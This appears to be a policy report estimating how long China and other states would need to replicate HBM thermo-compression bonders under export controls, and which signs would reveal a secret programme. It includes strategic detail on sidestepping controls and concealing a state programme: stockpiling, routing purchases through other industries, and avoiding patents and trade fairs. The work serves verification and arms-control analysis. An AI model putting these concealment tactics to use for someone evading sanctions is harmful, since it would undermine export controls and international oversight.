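| Wang and colleagues' estimate | 35% | 70% | 25% | 1× |
| Perfect stacking | 35% | 100% | 35% | 1.4× |
| Mature DRAM dies | 85% | 70% | 60% | 2.4× |

By these figures, even a perfect bonder would help CXMT much less than ordinary, mature DRAM would. But the figures come from a model, not measurements, and the same article calls stacking the "major obstacle" for CXMT's HBM.

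According to *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), a Russian summary of a report by the South Korean newspaper Chosun, only 25–30% of CXMT's eight-die stacks work at first, and about 70% of those pass the final test, which leaves 18–21%. The report gives a different explanation, attributing the failures more to the vertical connections and the stacking than to the DRAM dies. It says one HBM chip may have about 3,000 through-silicon vias. If one in 10,000 failed and there were no spares, about 26% of the chips would have a bad via.

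The two accounts may partly describe the same faults. The DRAM plant etches and fills the vias before the wafer leaves, so one analyst could count a bad via as a die problem and another as a stacking problem. Either way, a better bonder wouldn't fix it. American export controls also cover advanced tools for making vias, whereas Wang and colleagues say CXMT's packaging partners face fewer restrictions.

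CXMT has also had trouble with DRAM that it doesn't stack. In July 2025 its yield for DDR5, the current standard for ordinary computer memory, was just above 50%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025*. Early samples had been unstable at about 60 °C, and CXMT reportedly had to change the design. By November, ZDNet Korea had reported an estimated yield of about 70% for ordinary DRAM made with the process CXMT uses for HBM3. HBM dies are larger and have to perform better, so their yield is probably lower.

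Commercial choice also explains some of the delay. CXMT's operating margin was about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely from ordinary DRAM, which Wang and colleagues say is more profitable than its HBM and gives more than three times as many bits per wafer. Its share prospectus assigns 20.5 billion yuan to production lines and DRAM upgrades and 9 billion to research, but doesn't mention HBM. Li (2026), in *CXMT IPO leaves HBM off the funding list*, also concludes that CXMT is putting ordinary memory first. American export controls might give CXMT reasons to keep HBM out of a public document, but its small allocation of wafers to HBM is consistent with Li's conclusion.

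CXMT's delays are a poor guide to how long it takes to replace foreign bonders, because the company started late, could import at least some of its equipment, had difficulty with the dies and made more money from something else. A state without bonders would have to build them as well as solve problems like these, though it could work on several at once.

### Can a state just accept poor yield?

Low yields matter less to a government that wants accelerators badly enough to make the memory at a loss. CXMT is already planning to produce HBM3E with a yield as low as 20%. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's memory will cost more than foreign rivals', but Chinese chip designers can't get enough foreign memory, which can cost several times the normal price through unofficial channels. The city of Hefei paid for about 80% of CXMT's first phase, and investors it owns supported the company through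 nearly a decade of losses.

A state with enough DRAM capacity could tolerate the wasted dies. For a rough estimate, suppose a wafer holds 400 HBM dies and an accelerator uses eight stacks of eight dies each. With Wang and colleagues' yields, each wafer gives about 12 good stacks. Making 10,000 accelerators a year would then take about 540 wafers a month, or 0.2% of CXMT's total capacity at the end of 2025. Making a million a year would take about 54,000 wafers a month, or a fifth of that capacity. China could supply the wafers for either, but it would make less ordinary memory. A state with one small DRAM factory could supply only enough for 10,000 accelerators a year.

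But bonding can be too unreliable for tall stacks. If only 80% of bonds succeed, 17% of eight-die stacks and 7% of twelve-die stacks survive. A state in that position would do better to make shorter stacks and accept less memory per accelerator.

Poor yield also wastes more parts if tests miss the bad stacks. If 2% of the stacks that pass their tests fail after assembly, about 15% of accelerators with eight stacks will have at least one faulty stack. At 5%, the share is 34%. Each failure can waste a processor and seven good stacks, and a state under export controls is likely to be short of advanced processors as well.

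Weak joints that fail in use are worse still. A cluster of 10,000 such accelerators contains 80,000 stacks. If 1% of the stacks fail each year, the operators lose about two accelerators a day, and if 5% fail, they lose about eleven. A state could tolerate some failures because large training jobs can restart from saved copies, but each restart wastes time on thousands of other accelerators. A state can make up for stacks that fail in the factory by processing extra wafers, but it would still need good testing and reliable joints to keep a large cluster running.

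## How long would replication take?

Starting in late 2026, China could probably get its own TC bonders into working HBM production in about three and a half years. An industrial state with good precision engineering but no bonder makers would need about seven years, and a heavily sanctioned state with little of either about twelve. Each estimate could be wrong by several years. They assume the state aims only to make enough HBM for 100,000 accelerators a year, with at least half of the finished stacks working.

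### The formula

Replication has five parts, which combine like this:

T = max(D, P) + Q + F + Y

D is the time to design the tool, and P is the time to replace foreign parts. Engineers can look for substitute parts while they design the tool, so only the longer of D and P adds to the total. Q is the time to qualify the tool on a customer's line, F is the time to build the fleet, and Y is the time the factory needs to reach an acceptable yield.

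The last three can overlap too. A factory can practise on the first few bonders while the toolmaker builds the rest, so in a well-run programme only the longer of F and Y adds to the total time. A state in a hurry could also order parts for the whole fleet before the customer approves the design, but it might then have to rebuild every machine. Qualification is harder to overlap with design because the customer needs a working machine, and spending more doesn't shorten a 1,000-hour reliability test.

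### How many bonders is enough?

If each accelerator uses eight stacks of eight dies, 100,000 accelerators need 6.4 million dies in working stacks. If half the stacks fail, the bonders have to place 12.8 million. In theory, two machines could do this in a year, since a bonder rated at 1,000 dies an hour would place about 8.3 million a year at 95% uptime.

Real factories seem to get much less from their machines. ZDNet Korea expected Samsung and SK hynix to sell about 30 billion gigabits of HBM between them in 2026. At 24 gigabits per die, that is 1.25 billion dies. How many bonders they have isn't public, but recent sales suggest roughly 600, which would mean about 2 million dies per machine each year, a quarter of the rated output. If a home-made bonder manages half of that, or 1 million, the state needs 13 bonders for 100,000 accelerators, or about 130 for a million.

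Thinning needs even fewer machines. With die yields as poor as those estimated for CXMT, the same target would take about 91,000 DRAM wafers a year. Two grinders could thin them at only ten wafers an hour each. Since Hwatsing already sells thinning tools in batches, how long replication takes in China depends on the bonder. The estimates are based on the assumption that other states could develop a grinder in the time they need for a bonder.

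### Hanwha's five years

Hanwha Semitech is the best example of a newcomer to this market. It began developing a TC bonder in 2020 and won its first order from SK hynix on 14 March 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Supplied to SK Hynix HBM Lines*. It had no trouble buying parts, so that period reflects the time needed for design and qualification, with P close to zero.

The company was new to TC bonders but had long made other precise machines. According to its profile on the website of the trade body SEMI, it began making chip mounters, which place components on circuit boards, in 1989. It added wire bonders in 1996 and flip-chip bonders in 2009. In 2020 it added an ordinary die bonder, which it had developed with SK hynix in only 18 months (Lee, *Hanwha Precision Machinery and SK Hynix Succeed in Domestic Production*). That machine could pick up dies 25 micrometres thick, but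 it placed them only to within 4.2 micrometres, about twice the error that HBM allows.

A team that could build a good die bonder in a year and a half needed about four years to launch a TC bonder. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Semitek to Launch 'Hybrid Bonder' Early Next Year* (2025) dates the launch to 2024. The machine passed SK hynix's final test in mid-March 2025, and a second order followed within two weeks, for delivery by July (The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Semitek signs TC Bonder contract for SK Hynix HBM manufacturing*). By late May, orders had reached 80.5 billion won (about $60 million), and Hanwha said some machines had begun full operation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Semitek Opens Technology Center Next to SK Hynix*.

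The Korea Herald reports that Hanwha sold more than 90 billion won worth of the bonder in 2025. At 3 to 4 billion won each, that is between 22 and 30 machines, already more than the 13 in the target. Hanwha won two more contracts in January and February 2026. Its rival Hanmi had predicted that Hanwha would only ever get small orders.

There are reasons to doubt the sales figure. According to market shares publicised by Hanmi and reported by The Asia Business Daily, the four largest suppliers took 95.5% of revenue from HBM bonders in the first nine months of 2025, and Hanwha wasn't among them. The remaining 4.5% is about 23 billion won, so either Hanwha recorded most of its sales in the last quarter or the two sources counted differently. Late in 2025 a South Korean report also described Hanwha's bonders as still not in use, contradicting what the company had said in May. Hanwha had clearly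 passed qualification by March 2025, but its machines could have taken up to another year to start doing a serious share of the work.

A state programme could be faster or slower than Hanwha. Hanwha had a willing customer nearby, access to every supplier it wanted, and probably an engineer from Hanmi. But it spent only about 30 billion won on semiconductor research and development in the first half of 2025, and a determined government could easily spend several times as much. More money would help most with work that teams can do in parallel, such as testing five heater designs at once.

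Hanwha's hybrid bonder has taken longer than its TC bonder, which went from first work to qualification in five years. Hanwha delivered the first hybrid bonder, which SEMI's profile describes as a prototype, to a customer in January 2022. The second generation arrived in early 2026, and Hanwha still had to send it to customers for testing. Weak demand explains some of the wait, but Hanwha had not qualified a hybrid bonder more than four years after delivering the prototype. The estimates here therefore cover only TC bonders.

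Toolmakers' forecasts are a poor guide to how long development will take. In 2024 Hanmi promised a hybrid bonder for the second half of 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'HBM Boom' Equipment Sales Surge*, but it now expects to have only a prototype by then. Its Wide TC Bonder, a machine for larger memory dies, was also due in the second half of 2026, but *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (Chiang, 2026) reports that it will come out in 2027. If Hanmi, the market leader, falls behind schedule like this, a new state programme would too, so completed projects are a safer basis for estimates.

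### How long does a customer take to approve a machine?

Samsung's trials of an ASMPT bonder show how slowly a customer may move when it has no urgent need. ASMPT already had hundreds of TC bonders in production elsewhere. Samsung, which gets most of its bonders from SEMES, began looking for more suppliers in 2025. It tested ASMPT's machine in a laboratory until the first quarter of 2026, and the two companies then agreed to install one on a production line to check its performance and reliability. In April 2026 ZDNet Korea wrote that Samsung might still not adopt the machine, because it might perform poorly in production or the companies might not agree on a price.

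Other trials went faster. The Chinese toolmaker AMEC makes etchers, machines that carve patterns into silicon with plasma. AMEC (2013) announced that a leading South Korean chipmaker had qualified its new etcher in less than 12 months and then ordered it. The etcher was based on an earlier AMEC model, so the customer probably had less to check than with a wholly new machine. Hanwha's TC bonder took at most about 15 months from launch to approval, though SK hynix may have tested early versions before the launch. Hwatsing took about two years to go from its first approvals to batch orders.

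The figure for hybrid bonding is similar. The French firm SET installed a prototype at the research institute CEA-Leti in 2017, and the tests ended in 2019, according to CEA-Leti's *SET from the french alps to the world*. Those tests were part of a research programme, so a memory maker might have required more testing.

Qualification would probably take six months to two years, or about one year for a customer that wants the machine. In a state cut off from suppliers, the memory maker would want it badly, and the government could order engineers from both companies to work together. Six months is close to the minimum because few new machines pass every test the first time.

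### How long does the fleet take?

An experienced toolmaker can build a dozen bonders in a few months. Kang (2026) reports in *SK hynix orders new equipment worth 44.2 bln won for next-gen HBM4* that Hanmi won an order in June 2026 and had to deliver it by early September. TrendForce relays an estimate that the order covered around 15 machines. In late 2024 Hanmi could build 264 TC bonders a year and was expanding its capacity to 420, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Stands Tall in the HBM Kingdom... 'Unsung Hero' Hanmi Semiconductor*.

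According to the same article, each of Hanmi's bonders passes 1,000 inspection items, and training a fully qualified engineer takes about ten years. Hanwha, however, went from starting work to selling about 25 machines in under six years, with staff who had learned on other equipment, so ten years of training isn't a strict requirement. The figure probably reflects how Hanmi likes to present itself more than what building a bonder requires.

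A new maker would take longer than Hanmi's three months. Hwatsing takes eight to twelve months from ordering parts to delivering a thinning tool, even with a finished design. One year is a fair guess for building 13 bonders, because a small team could build several at a time.

### Etching was fast and lithography slow

AMEC's etchers are one of China's quickest successes in chipmaking tools. The company was founded in 2004, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). In July 2014 an American industry association told the US government that China already made etchers as good as those covered by American export controls. Officials visited a Chinese toolmaker and a foundry that used a Chinese machine. They concluded in a Federal Register notice (2015) that China could get enough etchers of comparable quality from a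 Chinese source, so the control no longer worked.

If the toolmaker was AMEC, as seems likely, this took about eleven years from its founding. The standard wasn't especially high. According to BIS's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), the assessment covered etchers for features of 65 nanometres or less, while AMEC's Korean customer was already using its machine at 20 nanometres. AMEC (2015) celebrated shipping the equivalent of its 100th tool that July, five months after the American decision, and some of those tools made LEDs. So well under a hundred machines were enough to persuade the American government that its control had failed.

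Winning a large share of the market took much longer. CSET found that Chinese firms had 11% of the world market for dry etchers in 2024, up from about 2% in 2019. Their share of the market for polishing tools rose more suddenly, from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, ten years after Hwatsing's founding. A toolmaker can sell few machines for years and then sell many as soon as customers trust them, so the absence of Chinese TC bonders from today's sales figures is only weak evidence of failure.

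China has made far less progress in lithography. CSET found that its share of the lithography market barely changed between 2019 and 2024. Even in i-line scanners, an old type used for simple chips, the Chinese firm SMEE had only 4% of the market more than twenty years after its founding. In September 2026, lithography still had the lowest share of Chinese-made machines of any kind of chipmaking tool, according to TrendForce's *China’s Chip Tool Push* (2026).

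TC bonders probably resemble etchers more than scanners, because a toolmaker can start with a mediocre machine and improve it in use. China's record in etching is also encouraging, because an etcher is at least as hard to build as a bonder. But AMEC could buy foreign parts and was led by experienced engineers from Silicon Valley. It also sold to chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and improved its machines to meet their demands. A toolmaker in a state that was truly cut off would have no foreign parts or customers, and would have such engineers only if it had recruited them beforehand.

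### Three starting points

The table gives a central estimate in years for each part of the formula, with a range in brackets. The last column shows which figures are based on a documented case and which are guesses.

| | China, late 2026 | Industrial state | Sanctioned state | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool design (D) | 1 (0.5–1.5) | 4 (2.5–5) | 6 (4–9) | Hanwha for the industrial state, guesses for the others |
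| Parts substitution (P) | 1 (0.5–2) | 1 (0.5–2) | 5 (3–8) | Guesses from the difficulty of heaters and spindles |
| Qualification (Q) | 1 (0.5–1.5) | 1 (0.5–2) | 2 (1–3) | Hanwha, AMEC and Hwatsing, a guess for the sanctioned state |
| Fleet of 13 bonders (F) | 1 (0.5–1.5) | 1 (0.5–1.5) | 2 (1–3) | Hwatsing's build time, a guess for the sanctioned state |
| Yield learning (Y) | 1.5 (0.5–3) | 2 (1–3) | 4 (3–6) | Samsung and CXMT, a guess for the sanctioned state |
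| Total with no overlap | 4.5 (2–8) | 8 (4.5–11.5) | 14 (9–21) | D or P, whichever is longer, plus Q, F and Y |
| Total if F and Y overlap | 3.5 (1.5–6.5) | 7 (4–10) | 12 (8–18) | D or P, plus Q, plus F or Y |

The low ends of the ranges assume that everything goes well, and the high ends assume that everything goes badly. Both would be unlikely if the parts were independent, but a badly run programme would probably be slow at everything, so the extremes can't be ruled out.

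For China, the estimate assumes that a complete cut-off begins in late 2026 and that the government tells memory makers to cooperate. PrecisioNext has already bonded samples, so it should only have to improve its design. The estimate allows one year for that and another for qualification. This is slower than Hanwha managed after its launch, because PrecisioNext lacks a close memory customer. China's memory makers are already learning to make HBM, mostly on machines that may be foreign. The time for yield learning covers raising yields from today's reported 20–30% to 50% and matching that on Chinese bonders. The central estimate is success in spring 2030. If the cut-off never comes, it could easily take longer, because Chinese memory makers would keep buying from Hanmi.

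The industrial state has companies that make machine tools, optics and motors, but none that makes bonders. It would have to develop them roughly as Hanwha did, with a larger budget but without SK hynix as a customer. Its engineers could probably make or adapt most parts within a year or two, well before the design was finished, so making parts doesn't lengthen the central estimate.

This estimate also assumes that the state can get DRAM dies with vias already in them. If it also had to start a DRAM industry, the time needed to build bonders would hardly matter. CXMT needed seven years to make its more advanced DRAM, even with foreign tools.

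Russia and Belarus are the obvious examples of sanctioned states, but there is very little public evidence about bonders in either, so the figures in this column are mostly guesses. They wouldn't start from nothing, because Belarus has Planar, a Soviet-era toolmaker that makes lithography and assembly machines. But neither country is known to make modern DRAM, so twelve years is probably too short unless someone else supplies the dies. Such a state might prefer to buy its bonders from China. AMEC, a Chinese toolmaker, already listed Russia among its customers' locations in 2015.

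### Which assumption matters most?

For China, the time for yield learning matters most. If building the fleet and yield learning overlap, and every other part stays at its central value, lengthening yield learning from half a year to three years raises the total from three years to five. Varying the time for either parts substitution or qualification across its whole range changes the total by a year, and varying design time changes it by half a year. The time to build the fleet doesn't affect the total, because yield learning would still be under way when the last bonder arrived.

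The estimate for China depends heavily on what yield is acceptable. A government that accepted 25%, about what CXMT reportedly expects from its HBM3E, could skip most of the learning and save about half a year. It would need 26 bonders instead of 13 and twice as many good dies, which would be a small burden for a country with CXMT's capacity.

For the other two states, the time needed to design the tools affects the total most. Going from the lowest to the highest estimate of design time adds two and a half years to the industrial state's total and four to the sanctioned state's. A stolen design that saved one or two years would reduce the industrial state's total to five or six years.

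The size of the target matters more than this suggests, because 13 bonders is a small fleet. Suppose China wanted HBM for a million accelerators a year and could build 72 bonders a year, which is how many thinning tools Hwatsing can build. The first bonders would take a year and the rest almost two more. Building the fleet would then take longer than learning to use it, and the total would rise from three and a half years to nearly five.

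### A stockpile could cover the gap

A state with enough foreign bonders doesn't have to stop production while it develops its own. If each machine bonds 2 million dies a year, six or seven imported machines would be enough for 100,000 accelerators a year, and about 62 for a million. At the prices TrendForce reports, 62 bonders would cost between 190 and 250 billion won, or less than $200 million. An order of that size wouldn't stand out much, since TrendForce relayed an expectation that SK hynix would buy roughly 100 for one expansion of its HBM4 production.

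Stockpiled machines wear out, especially without their makers' help. When Hanwha's bonders first arrived at SK hynix, Hanwha opened a centre beside the factory so that its engineers could check them often. A cut-off would end this kind of support on the first day, along with deliveries of spare heaters and software updates.

If 10% of the machines fail for good each year, 69% still work after three and a half years, or 46% if the failure rate is 20%. China would therefore need between 9 and 14 foreign bonders at the cut-off to keep up production for 100,000 accelerators until its own machines could replace them. For a million accelerators, with a wait of nearly five years, it would need about 100 to 180. There seems to be no public count of the TC bonders in China, but Chinese memory makers reportedly increased their orders in 2025, and a stockpile of 14 seems very likely.

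The stockpile would also speed up replication, because the factory could keep improving its yield on the foreign machines, so yield learning (Y) would run alongside design and qualification instead of after them. If Chinese bonders then matched the foreign ones within six months, yield learning would no longer be the longest part, and China's total would fall to about three years.

### Slow copies

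A state could also finish its design sooner by settling for a slow machine. If its bonder placed only 250,000 dies a year, an eighth as many as an imported one, the state would need 51 of them for 100,000 accelerators. Even at $3.6 million each, the top of the price range for a Hanmi bonder, they would cost about $180 million.

Settling for slower bonders, and building more of them, would help the industrial state most. Hanwha built its die bonder in 18 months, and a slow TC bonder mainly adds heat, force and about twice the accuracy. If adding these took another year, the design would be ready after two and a half years instead of four. The larger fleet might take two years to build instead of one, but the extra year would overlap with the two years of learning the factory would need anyway. The total would fall from seven years to five and a half.

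Slow copies would still have to be accurate, and 51 machines need more heaters, technicians and calibration than 13. Building them would save China little, because it already has a bonder fast enough to be useful.

### AI-assisted engineering

AI could speed up some of this work, most plausibly by writing control software, comparing designs in simulation, and choosing which recipes to test next. There seems to be no published measurement of how much time it saves in developing a machine like a bonder.

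The formula at least shows where faster engineering would help. If AI halved the time for tool design and changed nothing else, the industrial state's total would fall from seven years to five. China's total wouldn't change, because its engineers would still need a year to replace the foreign parts. To help China, AI would have to shorten qualification, yield learning or the search for parts, all of which depend on physical tests. AI could reduce the number of reliability tests by choosing better recipes, but each test would still take six weeks.

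## What signs would a state toolmaking programme give?

A programme that needs investors and customers gives signs years before it succeeds. A secret programme could avoid share filings, trade fairs and patents, which are the main sources of information on Chinese bonders today. It would have more trouble hiding its engineers and the trial machines it has to run at a memory factory.

The table lists the signs in rough order. The timings assume the industrial state's seven-year programme, which includes four years of design and one year of customer trials.

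| Sign | Years before working production | Who could notice | Innocent activity that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding and patents | 5–7 | Readers of budgets, filings and patent databases | Commercial toolmaking |
| Recruitment of bonding and motion-control engineers | 4–7 | Former employers, recruiters | Competition between toolmakers, robotics |
| Purchases of encoders, spindles and fast heaters | 2–6 | Parts suppliers, customs services | LED, display and ordinary packaging production |
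| Purchases of single foreign tools for study | 3–6 | Toolmakers, second-hand dealers, customs services | University research, a first trial order |
| Clean assembly halls | 2–3 | Satellites, builders, inspectors | Almost any precision industry |
| Trial tools at memory makers | 2–3 | Inspectors, foreign service engineers | Looking for a second supplier |
| Falling foreign orders and service while output holds steady | 0–1, or only afterwards | Foreign toolmakers, market researchers, customs services | Stockpiles, slower expansion |

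In China the early signs now add little, because Chinese firms are already known to be building bonders. The last two signs are more useful there, since they would show how close those firms are to production.

### Money, people and parts

Patents are easy to search, but patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after the inventor files it. There are also many to sort through. Naura filed 779 in 2025 and AMEC filed 259, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*, and most will have nothing to do with bonding.

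Spending on a bonder programme would be hard to spot. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that secret AI projects might leave a substantial money trail because they are expensive. A bonder programme is much cheaper. Hwatsing's plan for its next packaging tools costs about $20 million a year, which a government could easily hide in the budget of a state-owned company.

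Recruitment is a better sign when the recruits are specialists. The same work suggests tracking the hundreds to thousands of experts who could contribute to advanced AI, chip design or chip manufacturing. Few people have designed a TC bonder, and most of them work for about seven firms. If several of Hanmi's heater specialists left within a year for the same foreign employer, Hanmi would probably notice. Recruitment of motion-control engineers is a much weaker sign, because makers of robots, machine tools and electric cars all want them.

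A toolmaking programme's purchases of parts are hard to spot among those of larger industries. LED makers place tiny dies in huge numbers, so their machines need good stages, encoders and cameras. Display makers buy fast heaters, and a fleet of 13 bonders with two heads each needs only 26 of these, plus spares. China is also expanding its ordinary packaging plants. Its imports of wire bonders, which connect chips to their packages with fine wire, rose 93% in the first four months of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chipbook May '26 Edition* (2026).

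A supplier might learn more from an order's specification than from its size. A large order has more innocent explanations than a request for a small heater that cools as fast as a TC bonder's and survives millions of cycles.

Buying one foreign bonder to take apart would attract little attention while sales are open, since many honest customers also start with a single machine. Hanmi was an official sponsor of the Shanghai trade fair where it showed its bonders in March 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026). The maker might become suspicious later if the buyer never asked for spare parts or help with installation.

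### Buildings and trial machines

Satellites are much better at finding data centres than bonder workshops. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose looking for a data centre's cooling equipment and heat, but assembling bonders produces no unusual heat. Financial News (2026) reports that Hanmi plans to build its eighth factory on a 20,595-square-metre plot in an ordinary industrial estate, where it will probably look much like its neighbours from above. A fleet of 13 bonders is about 5% of what Hanmi's sixth factory could build in a year, so a small programme could use part of an existing building.

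Trials at a memory maker are harder to disguise, because the toolmaker needs a working HBM line and few factories have one. An inspector there could compare each bonder with a list of machines sold by known suppliers, and foreign service engineers might also notice a new machine. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reports that Chinese factories often place a domestic tool right beside the foreign one and run the same experiments on both. A careful state would move the trial to another building, but it would then need a second line or have to carry wafers back and forth.

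Investors can notice trials too. In 2024, before Hanwha won its first order from SK hynix, analysts were already saying that SK hynix was looking for suppliers besides Hanmi. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Hits New Low Amid 'Competitor Emergence'* reports that Hanmi's shares fell to their lowest price in a year after Hanwha announced the order. Investors would have had much less information if neither company had been listed.

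### Falling orders

If a memory maker stopped buying foreign bonders but kept producing HBM, it might have found a domestic supplier. Foreign toolmakers would notice the missing orders first, but outsiders can often track purchases too, because large orders become public. Hong (2026) reports that analysts estimated the number of machines in Hanmi's June 2026 order from SK hynix by dividing the order's value by a price of about 3 billion won per machine. Market researchers also sell packaging equipment sales figures by region and company, as in TechInsights' *Quarterly Assembly Packaging Equipment Regional Sales* (2025).

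Chinese data on chipmaking tools as a whole already show something like this pattern. According to SemiAnalysis, China's imports of chipmaking equipment in the first four months of 2026 were 13% lower than a year earlier, while unit exports of memory from the places where CXMT has its factories rose 39% in April. The value of those exports rose 776%, mostly because memory had become so expensive. Someone looking for secret toolmaking might take this as evidence that Chinese machines had replaced foreign ones.

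There are more ordinary explanations for the fall in imports. SemiAnalysis links it to slower expansion of Chinese factories. Equipment also arrives 6 to 18 months before it affects production, so the factories were still benefiting from earlier purchases. SemiAnalysis' *Chipbook Sample* (2026) adds that Chinese companies had stockpiled older lithography machines. A company with a stockpile can stop ordering tools for a year or two without making any itself.

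Customs data are also too coarse to show changes in bonder imports. China imported about $47 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to TrendForce's *China's 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025). TC bonders are such a small part of this that the total would barely change if China stopped importing them.

China publishes monthly imports for Anhui, where CXMT is based, but the totals cover goods of every kind, so they are unlikely to reveal a change in bonder purchases. CEIC's *China USD* shows Anhui's imports falling from $4.21 billion in January 2026 to $3.53 billion in February. The difference would pay for nearly 190 bonders at $3.6 million each.

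A machine's recorded origin can also mislead. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that China's direct imports of American chipmaking tools fell by more than 34% in 2025, to about $2 billion, while imports from Singapore and Malaysia reached record levels. The three largest American toolmakers still earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial year, according to TrendForce. They had moved much of their production to Southeast Asia, so an analyst who looked only at shipments from the United States would have thought China was giving up American tools.

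Orders for spare parts would be a more useful sign than orders for new machines. A factory that runs foreign bonders needs new heaters even when it isn't expanding. If its known orders stopped but it kept making HBM, it would have to be drawing on a stockpile, buying heaters secretly or using domestic ones. But an outsider also has to know how much HBM the factory makes, and export data won't show this if Chinese accelerator makers buy all of it.

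### How outsiders found Huawei's factories

Huawei's chip factories were too large to hide easily, but outsiders took years to work out who was behind them. Construction of three plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, began in 2022. Rumours that Huawei was involved in building five chip factories appeared in 2023, according to heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*.

In October 2024, Patel and colleagues combined a chart of how companies were related with satellite images. They found that Pengjin, a company they say Huawei controls, was building a factory across the street from PXW, a chipmaker on the US Entity List. Pengjin wasn't on the list, so it could import tools that PXW couldn't. Patel and colleagues suspected that the two would share them, but the images couldn't prove it.

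The Financial Times published its own investigation of Guanlan in 2025. It drew on satellite images, visits near the sites and accounts from several people familiar with the matter, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*. The images showed when the buildings went up and that they shared a distinctive style, but the newspaper needed its sources to identify Huawei as the main company behind them.

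One of the plants belongs to SiCarrier, a toolmaker that came out of a Huawei laboratory. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) says the company kept a low profile for several years. A patent brought it to public attention in 2023, and in March 2025 it showed about 30 tools at a trade fair in Shanghai. A state programme with one guaranteed customer would not have to reveal itself to attract buyers, as a commercial toolmaker eventually does.

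The Huawei case probably makes detection look easier than it would be for bonders. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That is more than 300 times the annual cost of Hwatsing's research plan. They also warn that a buyer can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them to any factory, so even an accurate customs record may not show where a machine ended up.

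### What people revealed about YMTC

Insiders mattered even more in the case of YMTC, the flash memory maker. The United States put the company on the Entity List in December 2022. In 2023 it was running a "top secret" project to use only Chinese tools and had placed large orders with Naura and others, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC making progress*. The surviving copy of the article is on a defence forum, so it is a weak source, but later reports are consistent with it.

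In April 2026, Reuters' *Chinese chipmaker YMTC plans new factories amid heightened US-Sino trade tensions* reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that Chinese suppliers had provided more than half the equipment in YMTC's third factory, which had not yet opened. Reuters' *China's top flash memory chipmaker targets more homegrown tools for new factory* later reported, also citing sources, that YMTC wanted a share of 60–70% in its fourth. YMTC had not placed formal orders for the fourth factory or begun building it, so the leak came well before any machine could have appeared in customs or sales data.

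According to these sources, Chinese firms supplied most of YMTC's cleaning and polishing machines, while the company still needed foreign lithography and inspection tools. The April report also mentioned domestic tools for "vertical stacking of chip layers", but in a flash memory factory that could mean etchers as easily as bonders. Even a good leak can therefore fail to show whether a country is making the tools a treaty covers.

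Official paperwork could fill this gap. Tom's Hardware reports that companies have to submit procurement tenders to prove that they meet the government's 50% rule for Chinese equipment. The government should therefore have a list of the tools YMTC buys and who supplies them. An intelligence agency that obtained the list, or an official willing to share it, could answer the question much faster than satellite images would allow.

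### Which signs would a secret programme still give?

Much of what the world knows about Chinese bonders comes from companies that sought publicity or had to disclose information. PrecisioNext advertised its sample tests, and Hwatsing had to explain its orders to a stock exchange. Liu (2026), in *China chip toolmakers move to consolidate in self-reliance drive*, used Piotech's filings to report that China's national chip fund held 16.5% of the company and that Piotech wanted to buy a maker of deposition and etching tools.

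A government could avoid giving these signs by putting the programme in a military institute or an unlisted state company, keeping the patents secret and staying away from trade fairs. If it already had a civilian bonder industry, it could also hide the programme inside a normal company, which would have a good reason to hire engineers and buy heaters.

Staff could still reveal the programme. China's EUV prototype became public through a press report, even though some recruits worked under false names. Suppose a secret bonder programme employs 260 people, the most that Hwatsing plans for its packaging research, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of telling an outsider. Over four years, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. With only 50 people it is 18%, but a smaller team would probably take longer to finish. These figures are invented, and a leak would help expose the programme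 only if someone believed it.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that governments encourage whistleblowers by offering anonymous channels, payments, and asylum for them and their families. The payments would be modelled on those of the US securities regulator, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Such offers might work less well in a country that watches its engineers' phones and controls their passports.

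The other signs that would probably be hard to hide are purchases from abroad and activity at the memory factory. A state can make the purchases less conspicuous by stockpiling parts early or ordering them through a display company. But it can't test bonders for HBM without HBM dies, so even a secret programme would need help from a memory maker.

Nuclear treaty inspectors have a mixed record of catching secret programmes. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found no known major failures in the strongest systems, but some weaker, earlier systems missed major violations. The strongest systems may also have missed violations that are still secret. Nuclear inspectors can measure traces left by uranium and plutonium, an advantage that bonder inspectors would lack.

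### Why most alarms would be false

A search for secret programmes has the same problem with false alarms as the screening of parts orders, but inspectors can reduce it by combining signs. Suppose a country has 1,000 precision-engineering companies, and two of them are secretly building bonders. Inspectors watch for three signs, with these invented rates:

| Sign | Chance in a secret programme | Chance in an innocent company |
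|---|---|---|
| Unusual heater purchases | 80% | 3% |
| Recruitment of bonding engineers | 60% | 4% |
| A trial machine at a memory maker | 50% | 5% |

Unusual heater purchases are the best of the three signs. On average, they flag 1.6 of the two secret programmes but also 30 of the 998 innocent companies, so a flagged company has only about a 5% chance of being part of a secret programme.

Several signs together are much stronger evidence, provided that they are independent. Each sign multiplies the odds of guilt by its chance in a secret programme divided by its chance in an innocent company. That is about 27 for heaters, 15 for recruitment and 10 for trial machines. The odds start at 2 to 998, or 1 to 499, so for a company with all three signs they become:

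1/499 × 26.7 × 15 × 10 ≈ 8

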